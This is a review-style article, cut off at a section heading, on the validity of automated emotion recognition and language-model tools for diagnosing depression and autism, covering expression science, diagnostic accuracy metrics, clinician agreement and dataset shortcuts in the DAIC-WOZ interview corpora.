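# Automated emotion recognition as an aid to diagnosing autism and depression: validity and ethical limits

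## What emotion recognition measures and how a diagnostic aid is judged

Emotion recognition systems are programs that infer a person's emotional state from voice, face, words, movement or body signals. *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* (Jordan, Terrisse et al., 2025) traces the speech branch of the field to the 1990s, when engineers interested in human–machine interaction looked for correlations between the acoustic features of a recording and the speaker's emotions. Medical uses came later, and depression has been by far the most common. *Computational Analysis of Expressive Behavior in Clinical Assessment* (Girard, Yermol et al., 2025) reports that 101 of the 1,321 articles published since 2010 in one leading journal of the field dealt with clinical assessment. Over half of the empirical papers among those 101 were about depression, and autism was the second most common subject.

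Some developers now offer emotion recognition software to clinicians as a diagnostic aid, a tool whose output the clinician weighs with other evidence before making the diagnosis. The weight the output deserves depends on what the software measures and how its developers tested it.

### Depression and autism in the clinic

A person with major depression has felt low, or has lost interest in nearly everything, for most of the day on most days over at least two weeks. They also have other symptoms, such as poor sleep, changed appetite, exhaustion, guilt, slowed movement or thoughts of death. No blood test or scan can diagnose depression, so clinicians ask patients about their symptoms. The most thorough method is the SCID-5, a structured interview in which a trained clinician checks the criteria for psychiatric diagnoses. The quickest is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which patients rate nine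 symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 3. The usual cut-off is a total of 10 or more. The PHQ-8 omits the question about suicidal thoughts but is otherwise the same.

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that begins in early childhood. To diagnose it, DSM-5, the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires both difficulties in social communication and restricted interests or repetitive behaviour. Clinicians usually combine a developmental history from the parents with direct observation. Many use the ADOS-2 for the observation. In this standardised session, an examiner leads the person through play, conversation and other set activities and scores their behaviour, including eye contact, gestures and facial expressions. Facial expression was therefore used as evidence in autism assessment long before software was involved, and it still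 is.

Girard and colleagues distinguish screening from diagnosis. Screening identifies people who may need a full assessment. It favours brevity over precision and accepts false alarms in order to miss few cases. Diagnosis has to confirm one condition and rule out other explanations. The PHQ-9 is used for screening, and the SCID-5 and ADOS-2 are used for diagnosis.

### The chain from signal to condition

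A system that uses emotion to diagnose a condition from a recording makes three inferences. It first turns a signal (pixels, sound waves, heart rate) into a description of an expression, such as raised lip corners or a flat pitch. It then infers a felt emotion from the expression, and finally uses that emotion to infer a condition that lasts for weeks or for life.

The first inference is the easiest to make. For faces, researchers have a detailed standard, the Facial Action Coding System, which divides every visible movement into numbered "action units" without interpreting them. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reported in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that software agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. In a 2017 contest between 38 algorithms on everyday images, however, accuracy was below 83%. Software has improved since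 then, but Girard and colleagues still list poor lighting, turned heads, background noise and overlapping speech as problems that spoil measurements. They add that these problems may be more common in recordings of young children, older adults and people with disabilities, in which case errors would affect some patients more than others.

Psychologists have long disagreed about the second inference, from expression to feeling. The next part of this section covers that disagreement.

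The step from recognizing an emotion to diagnosing a disorder gets less attention than it should. Unlike depression, sadness is a passing state, so a bereaved person can look and sound miserable without meeting the criteria for depression, and a depressed patient can smile through a twenty-minute interview. Distress also accompanies anxiety, trauma and much of ordinary life. Many studies compare people who have a single diagnosis with healthy volunteers, and Girard and colleagues point out that a difference between those groups may reflect general psychological distress. Clinicians rarely need help telling a depressed patient from a healthy volunteer, and the harder task is usually deciding whether a distressed patient has depression or something else.

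For autism, the third inference hardly makes sense in this form, because autism is not an emotion or a combination of emotions. If expression carries information about autism, that information is in how a person expresses feelings and responds to other people.

An *emotion-first* system labels the emotion and then relates the label to a condition. The labels usually come from a short list (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), or less often from scales of valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Many systems are instead *condition-only*. They use the same acoustic or facial features to classify people as depressed or not depressed without identifying an emotion. Jordan and colleagues, who call these two approaches direct and indirect, found 14 studies that applied speech emotion technology to psychiatric conditions, eight of them on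 depression, and concluded that most use in mental health research is condition-only. A product may therefore be marketed as emotion recognition even if its model doesn't identify emotions. The two kinds of system also need different evidence.

### Whether expressions reveal emotions

Girard and colleagues argue that computational measurement could address weaknesses in current practice. They say questionnaires depend on the patient's reading ability, understanding of the items and insight, while interviews take time and trained staff. Clinicians watch how patients move and speak, but even with training they struggle to quantify signs such as psychomotor slowing. Software can measure the length of pauses or the speed of head movements consistently, across thousands of people or across one patient's successive appointments. Girard and colleagues want these measurements to support clinicians'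 judgment, not replace it. (One of the four, Jeffrey Cohn, is chief scientist of Deliberate AI, a company with interests in this area, as the article discloses.) They also summarize earlier reviews. One, covering over 60 studies of depression, judged systems that work from face, head and posture to be far from clinical use. Another, covering 83 studies of visual markers of autism, found that most had taken place in artificial, tightly controlled settings.

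That argument rests on measuring behaviour, so most of it would hold even if a smile were no evidence of happiness. Barrett and colleagues object to the further step of inferring a feeling from a face, such as happiness from a smile. This *reverse inference* requires the probability of happiness given a smile, p(happiness | smile), whereas most experiments measure how often people smile when happy. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for treating a facial configuration as the expression of an emotion. People must make it most times they feel that emotion (reliability) and seldom otherwise (specificity). The pattern must hold across situations and cultures (generalizability), and the person must really be in that emotional state (validity).

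The evidence falls well short of showing that facial expressions reliably reveal emotions. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, people made the predicted face in about 19% of emotional episodes, and the intensity of the face correlated with the measure of emotion at an average of r = .32. There is little evidence on specificity, because most studies don't report how often the face appears without the feeling. After winning a match, only eight of 55 judo fighters produced a "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is reputed to mark genuine happiness. All eight were interacting with somebody when they smiled.

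Measuring body signals does not make it possible to infer emotion reliably. Barrett and colleagues reported that blood pressure in anger can rise, fall or stay the same, and that patterns which distinguish emotions in one laboratory's data tend not to replicate in another's. Researchers therefore have no independent check on what anyone feels, so they rely on the participant's own report or assume, for example, that a given film clip causes fear. The accuracy figures that developers advertise for emotion recognition thus measure agreement with labels that people assigned.

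Emotion labels on photographs often don't establish what the person felt. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) separate two questions that researchers have often confused, whether observers agree on what a face shows and whether they are right about what the person feels. Studies that use posed photographs can address only the first. Yet two-thirds of facial perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from four sources, most of them posed. A model that matches the labels on such pictures has learned what people think an emotion such as disgust looks like.

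Researchers disagree about whether emotions reliably produce their predicted facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols updated the earlier meta-analysis and got similar results. The average co-occurrence was .13 for complete expressions and .23 with partial ones included, and the intensity of the feeling correlated with that of the expression at .30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They estimate that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and that it would be larger if the analysis included studies that follow the same person across several emotions.

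Both readings of the numbers are defensible, and the quarrel is largely about the yardstick. For a theory of emotion, an effect bigger than most in the field is interesting. For a decision about one patient it is not much: a correlation of .30 means that the intensity of the face accounts for 9% of the variation in the reported intensity of the feeling. (The point about studies within one person does suggest that software might do better at following a known patient over time than at judging a stranger.)

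The best favourable data come from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The research team, which included staff of Google and of the emotion recognition company Hume AI, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. When they averaged the facial reactions to each video, the average face predicted the average reported feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. Participants were also told to use their faces expressively, which patients are not. The study is therefore good evidence that faces carry information about feelings, but weak evidence that software can infer one person's feelings from one recording, as an emotion-first diagnostic aid must.

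*Beyond Valence and Arousal* grants that when people in indigenous communities label faces in their own words, they agree with outsiders only on how pleasant and how activated a face looks. But it leaves open the possibility that sensitive cameras pick up finer patterns than people can see, which would help both kinds of system.

The objection seriously weakens the case for emotion-first tools but affects condition-only ones much less, because a condition-only model does not need a theory of what a frown means. Without such a theory, however, nothing in the model's design explains why a feature should be associated with depression, so test results are the only evidence that the model is valid.

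### Scoring a tool

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 are depressed according to a full clinical assessment, which serves as the reference standard. A voice tool is then used to assess all 100.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Tool does not flag | 5 | 68 | 73 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 68 of 80, or 85%. The first two conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for faces are sensitivity and specificity under other names. If a facial expression appears in 19% of episodes of an emotion, its sensitivity as a test for that emotion is 19%.

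A flagged patient would want to know how likely the flag is to be right, which neither figure shows. This probability is the *positive predictive value*, here 15 of 27, or 56%, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a health service uses the same tool to screen 2,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. The tool correctly flags 75 of the 100 but also flags 285 of the other 1,900, so only 75 of 360 flags are right, about 21%. If the same tool were used on a research sample that is half depressed and half healthy, 83% of flags would be right.

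Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 83% in the table, but a tool that never flagged anybody would score 80%. *Macro-F1* avoids this problem by giving both classes equal weight. For each class, F1 is twice the number of correct assignments, divided by the sum of the number of people the tool puts in the class and the number who belong there. For "depressed" that gives 30/(27 + 20) = 0.64, and for "not depressed" 136/(73 + 80) = 0.89. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.76. The tool that never flags anybody gets 0 for "depressed" and 0.89 for "not depressed", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

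Most tools produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a person is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The *AUROC* (or AUC) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person, and the AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the depressed person has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't reflect how common the condition is, so a clinic cannot use it alone to work out how many false alarms to expect.

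Small samples also make estimates of sensitivity imprecise. If a study includes only 20 depressed people, an observed sensitivity of 75% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

All these figures depend on a sound test, which researchers can undermine by accident in some common ways. The crudest is *leakage*, where information about the test cases gets into the training data. Suppose researchers cut each of their 100 recordings into ten clips and put a random fifth of the clips aside for testing. About nine in ten people will then have clips in both the training and test sets. A model can learn to recognise each voice and remember the diagnosis that went with it, and so score highly on the test even if it can't diagnose new patients. Researchers can prevent this by splitting the data by person, so that all of a person's clips go into the same set.

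Even when the data are split by person, a model can still rely on *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in one dataset but have nothing to do with the condition. If a team records its patients in a hospital and its volunteers in a university office, the model can separate the groups by the echo of the room, and testing it on new people in the same two rooms will not expose the problem. *External validation* can expose it, because researchers test the finished model, unchanged, on people and recordings from another source. This is a demanding test for models of expressive behaviour, since Girard and colleagues note that samples tend to come from universities or city clinics in rich countries, while norms of expression vary between communities.

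Even a tool that passes may not help anyone. It might flag only patients whose depression the doctor had already noticed, flag people for whom no treatment is available, or take up appointments with false alarms. Testing whether it helps requires a different kind of study, ideally a randomised trial that compares patients whose clinicians have the tool with patients whose clinicians do not, and counts how many in each group are correctly diagnosed, receive treatment and recover. Girard and colleagues call for such trials and observe that many systems have come out of research laboratories without them.

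### When clinicians disagree

So far the reference standard has stood in for the truth. For depression that is a shaky assumption.

Researchers measure agreement between clinicians with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each diagnose depression in 20 of the same 100 patients at random, they will agree on about 68 of them, mostly people whom neither diagnoses. Agreement on 84 would therefore give a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

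Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual manner and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports that agreement between the clinicians, measured by pooled kappa, was 0.69 for autism spectrum disorder. For major depression it was 0.28, both in adults and in children and adolescents, and individual sites ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 for adults.

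In the earlier example of two clinicians who each make 20 diagnoses, the second confirms about 15 of the first one's cases at autism's kappa of 0.69, and eight or nine at depression's kappa of 0.28. If software reproduced the first clinician's diagnoses perfectly and was scored against the second's, its sensitivity would be about 75% for autism and 42% for depression, even though it made no errors of its own. A poor score could therefore come from a bad tool or from unreliable reference diagnoses, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

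Asked to explain the poor agreement on depression, David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, and that the trials used two separate clinicians. The trial report also emphasizes overlapping conditions. One clinician may diagnose post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems in the same patient, while another decides that post-traumatic stress accounts for all the symptoms. Earlier trials for DSM-IV had used carefully selected patients and structured interviews, often with both clinicians rating the same videotape, which makes agreement easier.

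In the report, a kappa between 0.20 and 0.39 is "questionable" and anything from 0.40 is good. A 2012 letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, pointed out that a study of children's skin lesions had described values of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor", and objected to psychiatry holding itself to a lower standard.

These figures need two qualifications when applied to software. The 0.28 comes from ordinary clinical interviews, so a study that uses the SCID-5 should have a more reliable standard, though Girard and colleagues caution that structured interviews can also give inconsistent results. The autism figure, though good, is weak evidence about toddlers, and many families seek an assessment well before age six. A journal editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, notes that the trials included no children under that age.

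Depression studies often use no interview. Girard and colleagues report that many instead apply a cut-off to scores on a screening questionnaire and treat the result as a diagnosis. A voice model that scores well against the PHQ-9 can approximate answers that the patient could have given on paper in a few minutes. If the questionnaire makes systematic errors, the model can learn them from its training labels, and the test will count them as correct.

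## Detecting depression from recorded interviews: the DAIC-WOZ corpus and its successors

Much of the research on detecting depression from interviews relies on the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), whose labels come from a screening questionnaire. The corpus contains interviews with 189 English-speaking adults, including US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. Each of them talked to "Ellie", an animated on-screen interviewer. A person in another room operated Ellie (hence "Wizard of Oz") and chose each line from 191 fixed prompts, which include questions about sleep or daily life and short responses such as "uh huh" or "that's great". The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which collected the interviews, releases the audio, transcripts and measurements of face and gaze, but not the video.

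Participants filled in the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie, and 56 of them are labeled "depressed" because they scored 10 or more. (There should be 57; *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* (2025) corrects the label of participant 409.) Papers that use the corpus often overstate this questionnaire result. *DepFlow* (2026), for instance, describes the 56 as "clinically diagnosed with depression". *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) uses more careful wording and treats the task as screening throughout.

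Many of the same papers also use two later corpora, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. E-DAIC adds 86 people interviewed by a fully automatic Ellie, for a total of 275. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of them depressed. Its labels are better because clinicians made the diagnoses using DSM-5 criteria. Its interviewers were human and were told to say as little as possible.

*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a review later published in npj Digital Medicine, covers 129 results on detecting depression from people's own words. The field depends heavily on these recordings, with 73 of the results based on DAIC-WOZ or a corpus derived from it. Average accuracy was 80% when the reviewers pooled one result per dataset, a generous figure because they took the best model from each study. Balanced accuracy, the average of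 sensitivity and specificity, was 71% in the 16 studies where it could be calculated. Models did best on structured clinical interviews, at 84%, and worst on exchanges between patients and therapists, at 70%, though only two studies used such exchanges.

### How the interviewer's questions give the answer away

Several teams raised their scores on DAIC-WOZ by giving their models the lines of the interviewer, Ellie, as well as the participant's. They argued that the questions help a model interpret the answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected a simpler explanation for the higher scores, so they trained models on Ellie's lines alone.

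Burdisso and colleagues used Longformer, a language model built for long documents, and a graph network, which learns how strongly each word points to depression and so lets researchers see which words it relies on. On the 35 interviews of the corpus's development set, Longformer scored a macro-F1 of 0.72 from the participants' words and 0.84 from Ellie's. The graph network scored 0.85 and 0.88. When the researchers flagged only the people whom both versions of the graph network flagged, the score rose to 0.90, the highest then reported on this corpus from text alone.

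Ellie's lines contain none of the participant's language, so the information had to come from which lines the operator chose. The leak works like this:

1. In the second half of the interview, Ellie asks about past mental health problems, including "have you been diagnosed with depression?"
2. If the person says yes, the operator picks follow-up questions, such as how long ago that was and whether the person still goes to therapy. If the person says no, the interview takes another course.
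3. People with such a history are more likely to score 10 or more on the PHQ-8.
4. During training, the model finds that the follow-up questions tend to occur with the label "depressed". It can then classify new people by those questions without reading a single answer.

In one interview, a participant told Ellie they had been diagnosed at around the age of ten and had not been to therapy since their teens. The graph network used only four of Ellie's questions to classify this person. It did not use her question about diagnosis, which can't distinguish participants if the others are asked it too. Longformer scored as well with the second half of Ellie's lines as with all of them, but its score fell to 0.60 with only the first half.

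Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on all three corpora. In DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, they traced the shortcut mainly to three prompts: "How do you cope with that?", "Do you still go to therapy?" and "Do you feel therapy is useful?" In ANDROIDS, they traced it to questions about the person's family, work and how they had spent the past week. The table gives macro-F1 for models given only one side of the conversation.

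| Interviews | Longformer, patient's words | Longformer, interviewer's words | Graph network, patient's words | Graph network, interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS (average of five splits) | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

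The ANDROIDS result is the most striking because those interviewers were supposed to say very little. It is unclear why ordinary questions about family and work separate patients from controls almost perfectly. If the interviewers knew who the patients were, they may have spoken differently to them than to the controls.

The shortcut did not help every model. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, Longformer scored much lower with Ellie's words than with the participants' (0.53 against 0.68). Watawana and colleagues suggest that models which take more account of meaning may depend less on fixed phrases. They could be right, but the test set has only 47 people, so chance could explain much of the gap. The graph network's decline is at least as important. With the participants' words, its score fell from 0.85 on the development set to 0.59 on the test set, where a tool that flagged nobody would score about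 0.41. Researchers choose the settings that do best on the development set, so the scores they report from it are bound to be too high.

Ellie's questions carry a little information about depression that any reader could pick up, and training on the labels lets a model use it far more fully. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) gave Ellie's lines alone to 11 language models without training them on the corpus, and their median AUROC was 0.59.

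The leak would also matter in clinics, where Lin notes that automatic note-taking systems now record entire visits. Doctors ask more about depression when they suspect it, so software that analyzes both sides of a consultation may detect the doctor's suspicion and present it to the same doctor as a second opinion.

### Scores on new people and other corpora

In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) ran four checks on the usual way of testing these systems. For the first, they classified each of the 275 people in E-DAIC using a model trained on the other 274. Their best system combined the participant's words with a score from a language model. Its macro-F1 was 0.723, which they believe is the highest reported with this method.

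That system correctly flagged 54 of the 86 people with a positive questionnaire (63% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 34 of the other 189 (82% specificity). About 61% of its flags were correct, but almost a third of the people in E-DAIC count as depressed. If only 5% did, as in the earlier screening example, fewer than one in six flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Published scores are often much higher than 0.723. Burdisso and colleagues list one of 0.96 on DAIC-WOZ, from a system that combined both speakers' words with other signals. Most E-DAIC papers report results on the official test set of 56 people. To check whether results on that set distinguish good models from bad ones, Ishikawa and Duke built 96 systems that combined different inputs and learning methods. They ranked the systems once on the official test set and once by cross-validation on the other 219 people, training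 on four-fifths of them and testing on the remaining fifth in rotation. The best system in cross-validation ranked 20th on the official test set, the best on the official test set ranked 41st in cross-validation, and no system was in the top three of both rankings.

They also redrew the 56 test subjects at random 4,000 times to see how much the ranking depended on which subjects were in the set. The official winner came first in only 32% of the draws, and its plausible rank ranged from 1st to 19th. A lead of two or three points on E-DAIC therefore shows very little, even if the study was done properly.

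The third check was external validation. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced a published system that detects depression from Chinese interviews. It scored about 0.95 on new people from CMDC, the corpus it was built on. When they applied it unchanged to 36 people from MODMA, another Chinese corpus, its macro-F1 was 0.265. On a third Chinese corpus, PDCH, it scored between 0.127 and 0.446, depending on how severe symptoms had to be to count as depression. A system built on ANDROIDS fell from 0.955 to 0.400 on CMDC, but part of it was a model of Italian text, so a poor result in Chinese was to be expected.

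Some of these scores are low because the systems gave everybody the same answer. The Chinese system's 0.238 on E-DAIC is exactly what a tool would score by flagging all 275 people, and the Italian system's 0.400 on CMDC is what a tool would score by flagging none of the 78. The 0.265 on MODMA would fit a tool that gave all 36 people one answer and was right about 13 of them. In that case the threshold failed more badly than the ranking, because the system's AUROC was still 0.672. A hospital could correct the threshold using some labelled patients of its own, but this would help little on PDCH, where the system's AUROC was 0.564 at the mildest cut-off and below 0.5, worse than guessing, at the two stricter ones.

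### Language models as raters

The language-model score in Ishikawa and Duke's best system came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model that they did not train on the interviews. They told it to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, read the transcript, estimate the eight PHQ-8 answers and give a probability of depression. This probability alone had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.647 for the model they trained on the participants' words and 0.768 for the two combined. Adding the model trained on 274 people therefore made the ranking worse, though it improved the yes-or-no decisions.

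Ranking participants by the language model's probability required no labels from the corpus, but classifying each one as positive or negative required a cut-off. Ishikawa and Duke used the other participants' labels to find the best one, which was about 0.15, far below the 0.5 one might expect. With that cut-off, the model found 58 of the 86 positives and wrongly flagged 51 of the 189 negatives.

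Lin's experiment shows how much the results depend on such choices. He took the 11 open models mentioned above and varied the wording of the request, the answer format, the method of turning answers into a score, and whether the model received the whole conversation or only the participant's part. This gave 880 "raters", which he ran on all 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Their median AUROC was 0.75. For an average of 40% of the participants, two raters drawn at random from the 540 with an AUROC of at least 0.70 disagreed on whether to flag the person. Half of the 880 raters flagged one participant whose PHQ-8 score was 5, well below the cut-off.

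Most of this disagreement was about how many people to flag. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had nearly the same AUROC in their typical set-ups (0.81 and 0.80). In a group of 100 people with 30 positives, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the positives, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Trivial changes also had large effects. In a format where the model answered with a letter from A to D, Lin found that reversing the order of the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

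Lin used questionnaire results from 40 participants to reset each model's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between models fell from 40% to 20%. Disagreement did not fall much further because the models also rank people differently. Even when every model had to flag the same number of participants, two of the better models disagreed on 18% of participants. A patient's place on a waiting list for assessment could therefore depend on which model the clinic uses. The main results held when Lin repeated the analysis on the 86 newer interviews in E-DAIC.

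Lin's models were small by current standards (at most 21 billion parameters), and he took their answers without a reasoning step. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so the experiment cannot show whether psychiatrists would have agreed more. The kappa of 0.28 in the DSM-5 field trials gives some reason to doubt that they would have agreed well.

Larger commercial models have not done much better on these corpora. In *Dep-LLM*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, without any training on the interviews, alongside their own method. Dep-LLM has an open model summarise the interview under the headings of family, work, mental state and medical history, and then write an overall summary. The model then argues for and against depression under each heading, and the method gives more weight to arguments that the model wrote with less uncertainty about each next word.

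| Macro-F1 | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.691 | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.668 | 0.725 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.696 | 0.626 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.657 | 0.689 |
| Dep-LLM, using Gemma 3 12B | 0.818 | 0.733 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that their structured method, Dep-LLM, beats the commercial models, but the margin is thin. Their accuracy figures are consistent with the official test sets of 47 and 56 people. If those sets were used, Dep-LLM classified 40 of 47 people correctly on DAIC-WOZ, compared with 37 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 42 of 56 on E-DAIC, compared with 41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tried their method on 21 open models and entered the best one in the comparison, an advantage the commercial models did not have.

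Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller and older open model, scored 0.766 on DAIC-WOZ with a plain prompt, level with the best of the commercial models. Reading ability is therefore probably not what limits the scores. Thresholds may be part of the explanation, since Lyu and colleagues report only measures that depend on a threshold, and the thresholds of Lin's raters were often in the wrong place. The labels may also contribute. Even a good model will be marked wrong on somebody who ticked "nearly every day" on the questionnaire and then chatted pleasantly to Ellie about their family.

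Another method also performed well on one set of interviews and worse on another. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.90 for its trained system on DAIC-WOZ, against 0.76 for GPT-5. The trained system scored 0.71 on E-DAIC, although that corpus comes from the same laboratory and uses the same questionnaire and nearly the same interview.

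### Talk of symptoms, and what a questionnaire already provides

In their fourth check, Ishikawa and Duke tested what models that read transcripts respond to. They used a language model to rate how directly participants discussed their own depressive symptoms in passages of each E-DAIC interview. They then compared symptom-dense passages with nearly symptom-free ones from the same person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text model's depression score was on average 0.42 higher on the symptom-dense passages, while an audio model's score changed by only −0.004. Five repetitions with different random starting points gave similar results. The exact size of the effect depends on the language model's ratings, which no human expert checked.

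Depression does not come and go between one answer and the next, so a model that detected a lasting mark of it in someone's way of speaking should give similar scores throughout an interview. The text model's scores evidently depend on the topic, which counts against any claim that such software detects subtle signs a clinician would miss.

The software's answers may still be correct when they rely on what patients say about their symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke point out that talk of low mood, poor sleep, lost appetite or suicidal thoughts is clinically meaningful. It would be odd to require software to ignore it. A tool that reliably noticed when a patient mentioned four or five symptoms in passing could help a doctor who was focused on another problem, such as the patient's knee.

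That defence is sound, but if the software works by picking up reported symptoms, it has to compete with the PHQ-8, which collects the same reports, costs almost nothing and has public questions. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC cannot show that the software does better, because the PHQ-8 is their reference standard. If a participant played down their symptoms on the form and then revealed them to Ellie, a model that caught this would be doing what a clinician most wants from it, but the test would count its answer as a false alarm.

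Lin's raters needed questionnaires from about 40 local patients before their thresholds were reliable. The ratings added little precision to the estimate of how common depression was in the group that those questionnaires gave alone. They also tracked the severity of post-traumatic stress as closely as that of depression. The questionnaire scores for the two conditions correlate at 0.84 in DAIC-WOZ, so the corpus is poorly suited to testing whether a model can tell the conditions apart.

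The software would be most likely to help where patients aren't given a questionnaire. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes language prompted by an assessment from everyday language. Ellie's interviews produce the first kind, and symptoms are likely to come up because the questions cover sleep, therapy and past diagnoses. Symptoms may not come up in ordinary conversation. Fisher and colleagues found 70% accuracy for exchanges with therapists, which suggests that the software performs worse outside an assessment, although that figure is shaky. Showing that a tool adds something would require recordings of routine appointments, a SCID-5 interview as the reference standard, and a comparison with the PHQ-9 on the same patients.

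### What the voice adds

The audio model's scores barely change with the topic, but the same would be true of a model that detects nothing. Flat scores therefore can't by themselves support a voice-only screening test, even though a company selling one would want scores that don't depend on topic.

The sound of the voice has contributed little to detecting depression in these corpora. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* combined three models of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, one for the words, one for the sound and one for the timing of turns in the conversation. Tuning the weights on the development set gave 0.7 to timing, 0.3 to words and 0 to sound. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) drew the conclusion in its title from how people pronounce individual words in the same interviews.

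Some papers nonetheless report accuracies above 90% from voice recordings in DAIC-WOZ. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much of that could come from leakage. They cut the interviews into short segments and set aside 714 segments from 38 people as a test set. They then trained each model twice, on the same number of segments. In one version the training data included other segments from those 38 people, and in the other it did not. A model based on Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used speech network, classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when it had heard the speakers before, and 58.74% when it had not. (Calling everybody in the corpus "not depressed" would be right for 70% of them.)

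In the version with familiar speakers, the model's internal representation also identified the correct speaker out of 38 in 91% of cases, so the model's high accuracy probably came from leakage. Yeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the model to discard information about speakers' identity, but accuracy on new speakers rose only to 62%. Their best model reached 70% on new speakers.

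According to a review by Danylenko and Unold, cited by Ishikawa and Duke, at least six of 66 studies made this error of having the same people in training and test data, and another 16 described their methods too poorly to tell.

When Ishikawa and Duke tested the ANDROIDS system on other corpora, its audio component usually generalized better than its text component. The audio component reached an AUROC of 0.768 on the Chinese speakers of CMDC, which is impressive for a model trained only on Italian speech. It scored 0.625 on PDCH and was close to chance on E-DAIC (0.518) and MODMA (0.482).

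Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, merged DAIC-WOZ with the newer E-DAIC interviews and held out a random fifth of the participants for testing. Their model reached 82% accuracy on those participants from voice alone. The most important feature was how long people took to answer, which fits the slowing that clinicians see in depression. The same method gave worse results on Ellie's voice, so the model does not seem to be using the interviewer shortcut.

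The 82% score comes from the best of 15 combinations of model and features. The other 14 scored between 64% and 72%, and always answering "not depressed" would have scored about 67%. Since the test set had only 54 people, some of the best combination's lead is probably due to chance. Compared with always giving the more common answer, that combination made 60% fewer errors for men but only 36% fewer for women. This difference could also be due to chance, since the test set had only 30 men and 24 women.

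## Kintsugi's voice test for depression

The voice results from the interview corpora come from test sets of a few dozen people. Kintsugi, a startup in Berkeley, California, tested a voice-only product on several thousand. The company spent about seven years developing software to detect signs of depression in how people speak, regardless of what they say. It wanted to sell the software as an aid for clinicians, which required clearance as a medical device from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kintsugi closed in February 2026 without that clearance and released its latest model for anyone to use, so outsiders can now test it.

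### How the test works

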